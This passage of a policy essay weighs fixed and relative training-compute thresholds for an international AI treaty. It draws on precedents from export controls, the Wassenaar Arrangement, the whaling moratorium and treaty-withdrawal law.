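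They had a legal reason for that assumption. The AI Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the Act already has a relative standard, which rises as the most advanced models improve. On that reading, the fixed figure of 10^25 FLOP is now too low. Similarly, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American policy should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

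By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and had estimated the training compute of 25 of them. The largest was Grok 3, at 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 3's compute would have covered only six of those 25 models.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed thresholds and how many would exceed thresholds tied to the largest training run. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 and modelled how developers might divide future training among runs of different sizes. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year. But their median forecast for models within one order of magnitude of the largest run stayed at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

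### How the forecasts have done so far

The forecast for the fixed threshold looks reasonable. About a dozen of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list date from the first half of 2025. If developers kept up that pace, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, near the low end of Kumar and Manning's range. Bertuzzi reports that tens more are on the way, so the pace has probably increased since.

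The forecast for the relative threshold is harder to check. Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all came out in the first half of 2025 with estimated training compute within a factor of ten of Grok 3's. About five other models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably used more than 10^25 FLOP but have no estimate. The total for the half-year is therefore four to nine models, a rate of 8 to 18 a year, which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it.

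A threshold tied to the largest training run would probably keep a regulator's caseload far steadier than a fixed one. In a May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI found that a median of three models a year had historically used more than a tenth of the largest run's computation. In its median scenario, that number grows by 11% a year to 11 in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025. The 2030 figure could be as low as 3 if few companies can afford large runs, or as high as 56 if AI development spreads, so a regulator couldn't plan its hiring around a precise number.

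There is no full count for 2026, partly because companies disclose little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Some models newer than Grok 4 may have used more than 10^27 FLOP. If so, a trigger set at a tenth of the record should already be above 10^26 instead of at 5 x 10^25.

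### Three objections from the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues list relative thresholds among the options in their *Training Compute Thresholds* but raise three objections.

The first problem is that developers cannot plan. A company that starts a six-month run does not know where the threshold will be when the run ends. For a threshold that triggers supervision, this problem is small if the treaty forbids lowering it. A run that starts below the threshold then stays below it, and the only possible surprise is that a run the company expected to report no longer needs supervision.

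The second objection is that leading laboratories can influence the threshold through what they disclose. If a company falsely reported a run of 5 x 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 x 10^26, and every model trained with no more compute than Grok 4 would escape supervision. A real run of that size would cost at least $6 billion under the assumptions about chip prices and efficiency in Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), so a false report is the greater danger. A company could also hide a record run to keep the threshold low and its smaller rivals under supervision.

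The third objection, which Erben and colleagues consider the most critical, is that the rule ignores algorithmic progress. Suppose training efficiency triples every year. Under a fixed trigger of 5 x 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need about two years of progress to match Grok 4 without reporting the run. Under a relative trigger, the permitted size of an unreported run would also grow, by about fivefold a year at the recent pace. Together, the two effects would increase the effective compute of an unreported run fifteenfold a year, so it could match Grok 4 after about ten months.

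The largest training run also does not always produce the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than models such as GPT-5, which used less pre-training. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but performs comparably on several benchmarks. A relative trigger could miss a model like that.

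Ten months of supervision at each new level of compute may be enough if governments want early warning of what the biggest developers are building. But if they want to supervise every model above some dangerous level of capability, a relative trigger is a poor fit, because it rises with the largest training run and models that are still dangerous fall below it. The treaty could partly fix this by letting its technical body add individual models below the trigger, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act.

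### What inspectors would need to know

If the threshold is tied to the largest training run, a mistake about the size of that run changes the threshold for everybody. Inspectors enforcing a fixed threshold need to know only whether each run is above or below it.

Inspectors can estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. For example, 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3.5 x 10^26 FLOP if they run for 100 days at 40% of that peak. Language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60%, so if the developer conceals the true share, the estimate for this run could be anywhere from 1.7 x 10^26 to 5.2 x 10^26 FLOP.

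The second method multiplies six by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model trains on. For Llama 3.1-405B, this gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% below a more detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Allowing a tenfold gap is much too generous for a relative threshold, because if a developer overstated the record tenfold, a trigger meant to be one-tenth of the record would equal the true record.

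Inspectors would therefore need access to chip logs and training plans. Today's laws provide no independent technical check that companies' figures are accurate or that companies have disclosed every run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Outsiders' estimates are even less reliable. Epoch AI's method of estimating computation from benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures.

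Tying the threshold to the largest run also requires looking for undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues suggest a register of large computing clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers. Secret military runs would be the hardest to find. The treaty body could publish the trigger without naming the developer that set the record, but anyone could multiply the trigger by ten to learn how large a run a rival had completed.

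Finally, the treaty has to define a training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for things such as experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If one party counted only the final run and another counted all the research compute behind it, their figures for the largest run could differ by a factor of nearly ten.

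Unreleased models should count towards the record for the largest training run, because a company can use a powerful model internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may already fall under the EU AI Act. Abandoned runs should not count, because a company could otherwise raise the threshold with a run that produced nothing useful.

### Why a relative cap feeds on itself

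A more basic problem with a relative cap is that it limits the largest run, which then determines the next cap. If the cap is k times the largest run and developers always train up to it, the largest run after n updates is k^n times the original. The cap therefore grows without limit if k is above one and shrinks towards zero if k is below one.

The table starts from a record training run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP. For the two caps, it assumes somebody trains a model right at the cap in each round. For the trigger, it assumes the largest run grows fivefold between rounds.

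| Round | Cap at ten times the largest run | Cap at a tenth of the largest recent run | Trigger at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 x 10^27 | 5 x 10^25 | 5 x 10^25 |
| 2 | 5 x 10^28 | 5 x 10^24 | 2.5 x 10^26 |
| 3 | 5 x 10^29 | 5 x 10^23 | 1.25 x 10^27 |

The first cap, at ten times the largest run, would limit hardly anything except a sudden jump. At fivefold growth a year, developers would need about 17 months to make their runs ten times larger, and by then the cap would have moved. A smaller multiple would slow growth more effectively. If the cap were twice the largest run and changed once a year, runs could at most double each year. But the parties could get the same result from a published schedule that doubled the cap every year, without having to measure the largest run.

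The second cap falls a hundredfold between the first round and the third, to a thousandth of Grok 4's run. Nobody chose that number, and it isn't based on evidence about danger. The cap falls this way only if it is tied to recent runs, such as those of the past year. If the treaty counts every run ever made, Grok 4's run remains the largest and the cap stays frozen at 5 x 10^25. Counting every run also rewards cheating. A developer that broke the cap with a run of 5 x 10^27 FLOP would raise everyone's cap to 5 x 10^26, unless the treaty excluded illegal runs.

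The trigger avoids this loop because training above it remains legal, so developers' budgets and chips determine the size of the next record run. But it works only in a treaty without a cap. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, no new run may exceed 10^24 FLOP. If a relative trigger counted only runs made under that treaty, it would settle at 10^23 FLOP.

### Export limits that followed the market

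American export controls provide a precedent for a partly relative limit. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which restricted exports of the parameters, or weights, of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best of these open models.

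The second exemption existed because restricting a closed model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better one for free. But it also let one company loosen the controls on its competitors by publishing a large model, however dangerous that model was. The relative part had no immediate effect, because the largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1-405B, had used only 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP. It was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

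Export thresholds for supercomputers have a longer record. The United States restricted exports of fast computers, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1994, it had raised the threshold in its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year, it set separate limits for different groups of countries. The table gives the speeds above which exports to countries such as China, India and Russia needed an individual licence.

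| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In a little over six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold. Both limits were fixed numbers that officials had to raise themselves, and they kept doing so because ordinary computers caught up. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the controls.

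The increases were based on how widely available fast computers had become, not on evidence that they had become less dangerous. The 1995 decision relied heavily on a Stanford University study of which computers were already too widespread to control. In 1998, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study had little empirical evidence that those computers were too widespread to control, and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them for military purposes. A 1997 law required the president to report on military uses and national security before raising the limits. In 2002, the auditors concluded that the report justifying the increase to 190,000 MTOPS had not adequately addressed these issues.

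Raising the limits still made some sense, since requiring a licence for a computer sold everywhere mostly burdens exporters. The same reasoning supports raising a trigger when it covers more models than inspectors can examine, but not raising a cap, because a dangerous training run is no safer when more companies can afford it.

### A relative trigger that is harder to manipulate

A treaty that only monitors training could still use a relative trigger if it limited the influence of any one developer. It could rank developers by their largest run and base the trigger on the third-ranked developer's run instead of the overall record. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures, which lack estimates for Google's newest models, xAI ranked first with Grok 3 at 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic second at 1.5 x 10^26 and OpenAI third at 6.4 x 10^25. If xAI had overstated its run tenfold, a trigger based on the record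 would have risen tenfold, while one based on the third developer would not have changed. If OpenAI had overstated its run tenfold instead, Anthropic would have become third and the trigger would have risen by a factor of 2.3.

As another safeguard, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend in frontier training computation instead of to one run. This would make changes to the threshold smoother and easier to predict, though the parties would have to agree on how to calculate the trend.

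The treaty could also limit increases in the threshold to fivefold a year and require inspectors to verify the training run used to justify each increase. If they could not, perhaps because a deadlock had left their posts empty, the old threshold would stay in force. It would then cover a growing number of models, giving developers a reason to want inspections to resume.

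## Allowing individual states to be stricter during a deadlock

The default rules described so far all produce one threshold for every party. A treaty can also keep the common threshold unchanged and include a stricter-measures clause, which lets any government set a lower threshold at home. The treaty's threshold then serves as a minimum standard of protection. If the common cap is 10^24 FLOP, a party may apply a cap of 10^23 to its own developers, but not 10^25.

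### Four versions of the clause

According to CITES's *Interpretation of Article XIV, Paragraph 1*, a French paper for the parties to the endangered species convention, treaties often include a clause allowing stricter national measures in recognition of each state's sovereignty over its own resources. The wording varies. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, quoted on UNEP's *Article 2* page, protects the right to adopt "domestic measures additional to" the treaty's own. The *CITES Convention* (1973) allows "stricter domestic measures", up to a complete ban. Nothing in the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) prevents a party from "imposing additional requirements" to better protect health and the environment. Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) allows "more stringent protective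 measures" for the environment.

| Treaty | Must a stricter state notify anyone? | What else must its measure comply with? |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Not under the clause | International law and the convention |
| CITES | Not under the clause | Nothing named in the clause |
| Basel Convention | Yes, for import or export bans and national definitions of hazardous waste | International law and the convention |
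| EU treaty, Article 193 | Yes, the European Commission | The EU treaties |

None of the clauses mentions trade law by name, but the Vienna and Basel clauses require stricter measures to comply with international law, which includes trade law. Article 193 requires them to comply with the EU treaties, which protect trade between member states.

The Basel Convention also requires parties to help enforce one kind of stricter national measure. If a party notifies the others that it has banned imports of hazardous waste, they must stop their exporters from sending waste there. Similarly, if a government announced a lower cap, a compute treaty could require the other parties to stop cloud companies on their territory from selling that country's developers enough computation to exceed it.

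### What willing states gain

States often use clauses that let them adopt stricter rules than a treaty requires. The CITES secretariat's *Cooperation between Parties and Promotion of Multilateral Measures* (2007) reported that, of the parties that filed reports for 2003 and 2004, 75% had stricter rules on trade in listed species and 65% had stricter rules on possession. The secretariat thought the clause had probably persuaded some states to join. A similar clause in an AI treaty might attract a cautious government, which could accept a common cap it considered too high and apply a lower one itself.

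A state can also test a stricter threshold. A government that lowers its reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP will soon know how many more reports arrive and how many staff it needs to read them. Other governments can then copy a rule that already works, and if enough do, they may form a coalition, as 67 WTO members did with their agreement on electronic commerce. A lower cap is harder to test this way because, if developers leave, nobody can tell whether the cap was too low or they left because only one country applied it.

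Some governments have also misused their right to take stricter measures under CITES. The secretariat lists protection of local producers among the reasons for such measures, and notes that bans on importing wild birds benefit breeders in the importing countries. Some parties fear that stricter measures harm conservation in the animals' countries of origin, according to CITES's *Interpretation of Article XIV, paragraph 1, of the Convention*. The parties recommended that governments consult those countries first and send the secretariat details of their measures, but by 2007 governments had followed neither recommendation consistently.

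An AI treaty should therefore require a state to give notice of a lower threshold. It should also require the state to apply that threshold equally to domestic and foreign developers, so that it can't use the clause to demand a competitor's training code while sparing its own companies. Drafters could go further and require reasons, as European Union law does when a government wants a new environmental rule stricter than the EU's common internal market rules. But a duty to give reasons invites disputes about whether the reasons are good enough, which could slow down a state that wants to act during a deadlock.

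### Why a lower cap costs more than a lower trigger

Lowering its own trigger mostly adds paperwork for a state's developers, but lowering its own cap limits the capability of the models they can train. If a state lowers its cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP while others keep theirs, and training efficiency triples every year, its developers will need about two years to match what their rivals can train today. Those rivals will improve at the same rate, so the gap will stay at about two years for as long as the caps differ. Developers could also rent chips in a country with the higher cap, or move there. The state would then lose part of its industry and its supervision of those training runs, without preventing any of them.

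A state that lowered its compute cap alone would get less protection than states get from many environmental measures. A ban on importing hazardous waste keeps the waste out of a country whatever its neighbours do, but a country with a lower cap is still exposed to dangerous models trained elsewhere. Governments with no large developers give up little by lowering their caps, but they also prevent very little.

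Acting alone can also weaken a cautious state's position in the negotiations. Suppose the two states in the earlier example are stuck at a common cap of 10^25, and the cautious state lowers its own to 10^24. The permissive state's developers can now use ten times as much computation as their rivals, and its government no longer has to offer anything in return for the cautious state's restraint. A government might still go first if its developers were far ahead, or if it thought an accident in one of its own laboratories was the most likely disaster, but few governments are likely to be in either position.

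### Tightening only when others match

A treaty could reduce this risk by letting states make conditional cuts, as follows:

1. A party deposits a declaration that sets a lower cap, such as 3 x 10^23 FLOP, and names the states that must match it.
2. The lower cap binds nobody until every named state has made the same declaration.
3. All of them then lower their caps on the same date, and the treaty's inspectors check their developers' runs against the new number.
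4. If one of them later returns to the common cap, the others may follow after three months' notice.

Making a lower cap conditional on the rival matching it helps even if each government would most like only its rival to cut. If the rival refuses to match, both caps stay at 10^24, so it gains no advantage by refusing. A government that prefers two low caps to two high ones therefore has a reason to match. It could still cheat after matching, so the lower cap needs inspection as much as the common one does.

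Conditional cuts cannot settle a disagreement about what the threshold should be. In the example, the permissive state wants 10^26 and would never match a cap of 3 x 10^23. Conditional cuts are more useful when the leading states agree on a change but a smaller party vetoes it or holds up the vote to win a concession on something else.

Choosing which states to name is also difficult. Any named state can prevent the cut, so naming too many recreates the veto, while naming too few gives developers outside the group an advantage. A declaration could instead take effect once states with, say, 80% of the world's AI chips had matched it, but the United States probably has enough of them to block the cut alone.

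### Reaching developers abroad

A strict state can also try to influence training abroad, for example by refusing market access to any model trained above its own cap. A government with a large market would have leverage, because a developer that wanted to sell a model there would have to train one within the cap. But the developer could still use a larger model internally or sell it elsewhere, and the government would need reliable records of training runs in countries where it had no inspectors.

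The other method is to restrict chip exports. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the controls simply by renting American chips in a third country. The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

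The rule shows how a state that controls the chip supply could stop training from moving abroad. But it depends on who is training the model, whereas a compute cap applies to any run above a given size. China would have good reason to see such a measure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute on arms and security, say China responded to earlier American technology controls with its own export controls on critical minerals. In a treaty that needs both governments, using chip exports to enforce a stricter national cap could lose more cooperation than it gained.

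### How export controls got around Russia's veto

The closest test of matching national rules comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members keep a common list of goods whose export each should control, and they change the list by consensus. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

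Russia, a member, has blocked several major additions to the list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members cannot expel it, because the group has no procedure for expulsion. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explains that a change in membership also needs consensus.

Other members therefore began controlling the blocked technologies under their own laws. The arrangement is informal and each state decides what its own exporters may sell, so they did not need a stricter-measures clause. Spain, the Netherlands and Lithuania adopted national lists in 2023, and many more states followed in 2024.

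| Date | State | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | France | Quantum computers and advanced semiconductors |
| March 2024 | United Kingdom | The same, and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) |
| June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computers and advanced semiconductors |
| July 2024 | Italy | Semiconductors and quantum technologies |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor technology and additive manufacturing |
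| September 2024 | Netherlands | More chipmaking equipment |
| September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computers and scanning electron microscopes |

CSIS also lists new or updated controls in Spain, Australia, Finland and Norway that year. Switzerland added quantum technologies to its export controls in 2025 (Choucair, 2025, *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies*).

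The United States rewarded countries that matched its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires American exporters to get a licence to ship the newly controlled goods anywhere in the world, but Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes a new exception for countries with equivalent controls. By CSIS's count, eleven countries qualified for the exception for at least some of 24 technologies. This resembles conditional tightening, except that the American controls applied from the start and only the exception depended on what other countries did.

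In the EU, too, when one member state puts an item on its national control list, any other may require a licence for the same item. The Commission published a compilation of these lists for that purpose in July 2026 (Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026)).

National lists left gaps, however. They differed in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Because goods move freely inside the EU, a company could in principle send a controlled item to a member state without the same control and export it from there. The EU solved this by relying on agreement among its own 27 members instead of consensus among 42 states. On 23 May 2025, all 27 told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission then added those items to the EU's common list,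 and the change took effect that November. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported that the United Kingdom brought in broadly similar rules on 16 December 2025.

The EU used the method again in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the September update covered more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. The update took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The European Commission has asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

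### What happened to the common list

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have kept updating controls on less contentious items. At their December 2025 meeting, they updated control-list entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed some temperature sensors, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement lists no new controls on quantum computers or chipmaking equipment. Members were due to meet again in December 2026.

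The national controls relieved much, but not all, of the pressure to repair the list, because states that wanted to control the most urgent technologies could already do so. European industry groups complained to policymakers about uncoordinated national rules, and some urged a separate EU regime. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are not members, have adopted controls similar to the common list, so they may not control an item that appears only on national lists. CSIS's list of states with new controls in 2024 also omits India and Türkiye, which are members.

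Bromley and Maletta point out that proposals to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement have gained little support, and that members used its meetings to discuss the controls they later adopted nationally. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* likewise found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing export control groups. But the United States has become less involved, and in March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. *Export Controls Beyond Security* is more pessimistic, arguing that relying on unilateral controls speeds up fragmentation and encourages major powers to use them as weapons.

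It is hard to blame the national controls for the failure to repair the list. Russia would probably have kept its veto even without them, and the other members had no legal way to remove it.

The method worked as well as it did because the countries that make the most advanced chipmaking equipment, including the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, were willing to act and could leave Russia out without losing much. Export controls are also easier to accept than a compute cap, because they mainly reduce sales by a country's companies, while a cap limits what its own developers can build. If a minor party vetoed a lower cap, matching cuts by the United States and China could achieve nearly as much as lowering the cap for everyone. If the United States or China vetoed it, the other states' stricter limits would not bind that country, just as the interim trade appeals arrangement does not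 bind the United States.

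## Whether a harsh default produces agreement or withdrawal

Some of these default rules would badly hurt at least one party if talks failed. For example, a cap might fall by two-thirds every year, or expire and let every rival train without limit. Supporters of such rules expect governments facing an outcome they dislike to make concessions, mostly near the deadline, and expect few to leave. Critics expect those governments to object, cheat or withdraw, so that the default binds only the states that were always willing to accept it.

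Whether a harsh default produces agreement or withdrawal depends on how bad each state thinks leaving would be, so bargaining theory alone cannot settle the question. The ban on commercial whaling provides forty years of evidence about an unusually harsh default.

### Zero until three-quarters agree

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member governments, and changing a limit takes a three-quarters majority. On 23 July 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* notes that the eight countries that still had whaling industries strongly objected.

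The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season and required the commission to assess the effects and consider other limits "by 1990 at the latest". The zero limits have no end date, so they stay in force until three-quarters of the voting members agree on something else.

The whaling treaty also lets a government exempt itself from a decision by filing an objection within 90 days, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union all hunted under objections at first. The table adds up figures from the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*, leaving out hunting by indigenous peoples. Each row combines a calendar year with the Antarctic season that began that year.

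| Year | Whales killed under objections or reservations | Whales killed under scientific permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 | 1,555 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| 1993 | 157 | 399 | 556 |
| 1998 | 625 | 490 | 1,115 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |
| 2008 | 574 | 1,004 | 1,578 |

In 1986, countries that had objected to the whaling treaty's zero catch limit took 97% of the catch, but two years later commercial hunting had stopped. The Soviet fleet no longer appears in the figures after the 1986/87 season, and Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to end its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*. Japan therefore accepted the limit only after pressure from outside the treaty. Norway paused its commercial hunt but kept its objection, and resumed hunting in 1993.

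Catches have still been far lower than before the ban. EIA's *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling* (2022) reports that whalers killed almost three million great whales between 1900 and 1982, or about 36,000 a year. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland, the only countries still whaling commercially, killed more than 44,000 between 1986 and August 2024, or roughly 1,100 a year. The ban does not explain the whole drop. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that whaling was already declining by the 1970s because so few whales were left, and that some fleets had stopped before the ban.

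### How the whaling countries got around the ban

Japan replaced its commercial hunt with a scientific one. The treaty lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research, and Japan killed 17,637 whales under its permits between 1987 and 2019, according to Statista. Other members accused Japan of using the permits to hunt commercially.

Iceland had no objection in place. In 1992, scientists at the International Whaling Commission (IWC) suggested that minke whales in the North Atlantic and Antarctic could sustain some hunting. EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban* recounts that members still refused to set a quota, and Iceland left. Ten years later it returned with a reservation, a statement that exempts a state joining a treaty from part of it. The IWC's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) records that members accepted Iceland by 19 votes to 18. By leaving and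 rejoining, Iceland obtained the exemption that Norway got by objecting in time. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. In its announcement, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that members had never properly considered changing the ban on commercial whaling, although they were supposed to do so by 1990. Japan would now hunt commercially in its own waters but stop whaling in the Antarctic. This was a loss, since the Antarctic had supplied 681 of the 1,004 whales Japan took in 2008. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research notes that by withdrawing, Japan lost its rights under the treaty, including the research permits.

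Japan's hunt shrank at first. Its deep-sea fleet took 212 whales in 2021, according to the International Whaling Commission. The hunt has since grown again. EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that the EU cited a "significant expansion" of Japanese whaling when it proposed a resolution supporting the ban. Members adopted the resolution by 37 votes to 12.

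### Why no compromise passed

If harsh defaults produce deals, the whaling countries should have offered concessions to escape the zero limit, and the other members should have accepted some of them. The whaling countries did make offers. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) describes the most serious attempt at a deal, a 2010 proposal by the IWC's chair and vice-chair. The IWC would have kept the ban in the text but accepted and managed the existing hunts for ten years, and in return Norway and Japan would have cut their catches substantially. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who defends whaling, blames the proposal's failure on campaign groups and on public opinion in countries such as Australia. Members also rejected, year after year, Japan's request for a small quota of minke whales for four coastal towns.

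Votes on lifting the ban never came close to three-quarters. In 2006, members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the ban was no longer necessary, but it stayed in place. Japan's last proposal before it left lost by 27 votes to 41, according to One Green Planet. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that a resolution that could have led back to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the October 2026 meeting in Hobart.

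The pressure to compromise failed because it fell on only one side. Governments opposed to whaling preferred a catch limit of zero to any compromise.

This was less obvious when the International Whaling Commission adopted the moratorium in 1982. Morishita quotes the British delegation in 1981 as wanting "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain called the measure a temporary interruption when voting for it. Morishita chose these statements to support a case, but they suggest that some governments voted for a pause and ended up with something permanent. By 1994, members had also created an Antarctic sanctuary where commercial whaling is prohibited regardless of how many whales there are.

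A harsh default on compute could acquire defenders in the same way. Suppose a cap falls to 10^23 FLOP during a deadlock and both governments dislike it. Five years later, one of them may see 10^23 as the only safe level and so have no reason to negotiate.

The whaling record favours critics of harsh defaults on the question of agreement. Forty years of zero limits have produced no deal, and the three countries that most wanted to hunt all found a legal way to do it. The limits did restrain almost everyone else, as supporters can point out, and Japan took 33 years to leave. But Japan could wait partly because its research permits let it keep hunting. Whaling was also a shrinking industry, whereas AI developers want larger training runs every year. Leaving an AI treaty could also do more damage, because a dangerous model could harm every other country, while hunting a few hundred whales does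 them limited harm.

### How often states leave treaties

States rarely withdraw from treaties. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of those agreements (3.5%) had lost any member. Some of the withdrawals were friendly, because states often leave an old treaty when they join its replacement.

These figures provide little evidence about harsh defaults, because few treaties have them. But they include some states that left over rules they disliked and others that left to gain influence. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined each after pressing it to change. A powerful state facing a falling compute cap might also leave in order to negotiate its return on better terms.

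Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found withdrawal clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two states. More than half of the security agreements had no such clause. When a clause requires notice, the period is usually twelve or six months.

Helfer compares withdrawal clauses to an insurance policy. More states will sign a treaty, and accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when it turns out badly. But easy withdrawal also makes states less willing to invest in complying, because their partners may soon leave. For a harsh default, the first effect may matter more, since few governments would accept an automatic cut in their AI industry without a way out.

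### What the law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is unrelated to the ozone convention of the same name, provides the background rules. Finke quotes three of its articles:

- Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that is silent about withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. If it may leave, it must give twelve months' notice.
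- Under Article 62, a state may leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

A compute treaty without a withdrawal clause would be hard to leave lawfully. Opponents of a withdrawal could cite an early draft of Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which listed disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely, although the final text dropped the list.

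Article 62 would be of little use to a state that disliked a harsh default. If the treaty says that the cap falls when talks fail, the parties have plainly foreseen that change. They have plainly foreseen algorithmic progress too. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify under Article 62, but suggests that one likely case is a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have.

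The law has limited power to stop a government that is determined to leave a treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention, and Helfer calls it an open question whether these rules bind states as custom. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that leaving required every other party's consent, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the treaty. But in 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons, though many states still do not recognise that withdrawal.

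Arms control treaties often let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and they generally let the state itself judge whether this has happened. A government that wanted to escape a falling cap could probably satisfy such a clause by declaring that such events had endangered its interests.

### How much notice a state should give

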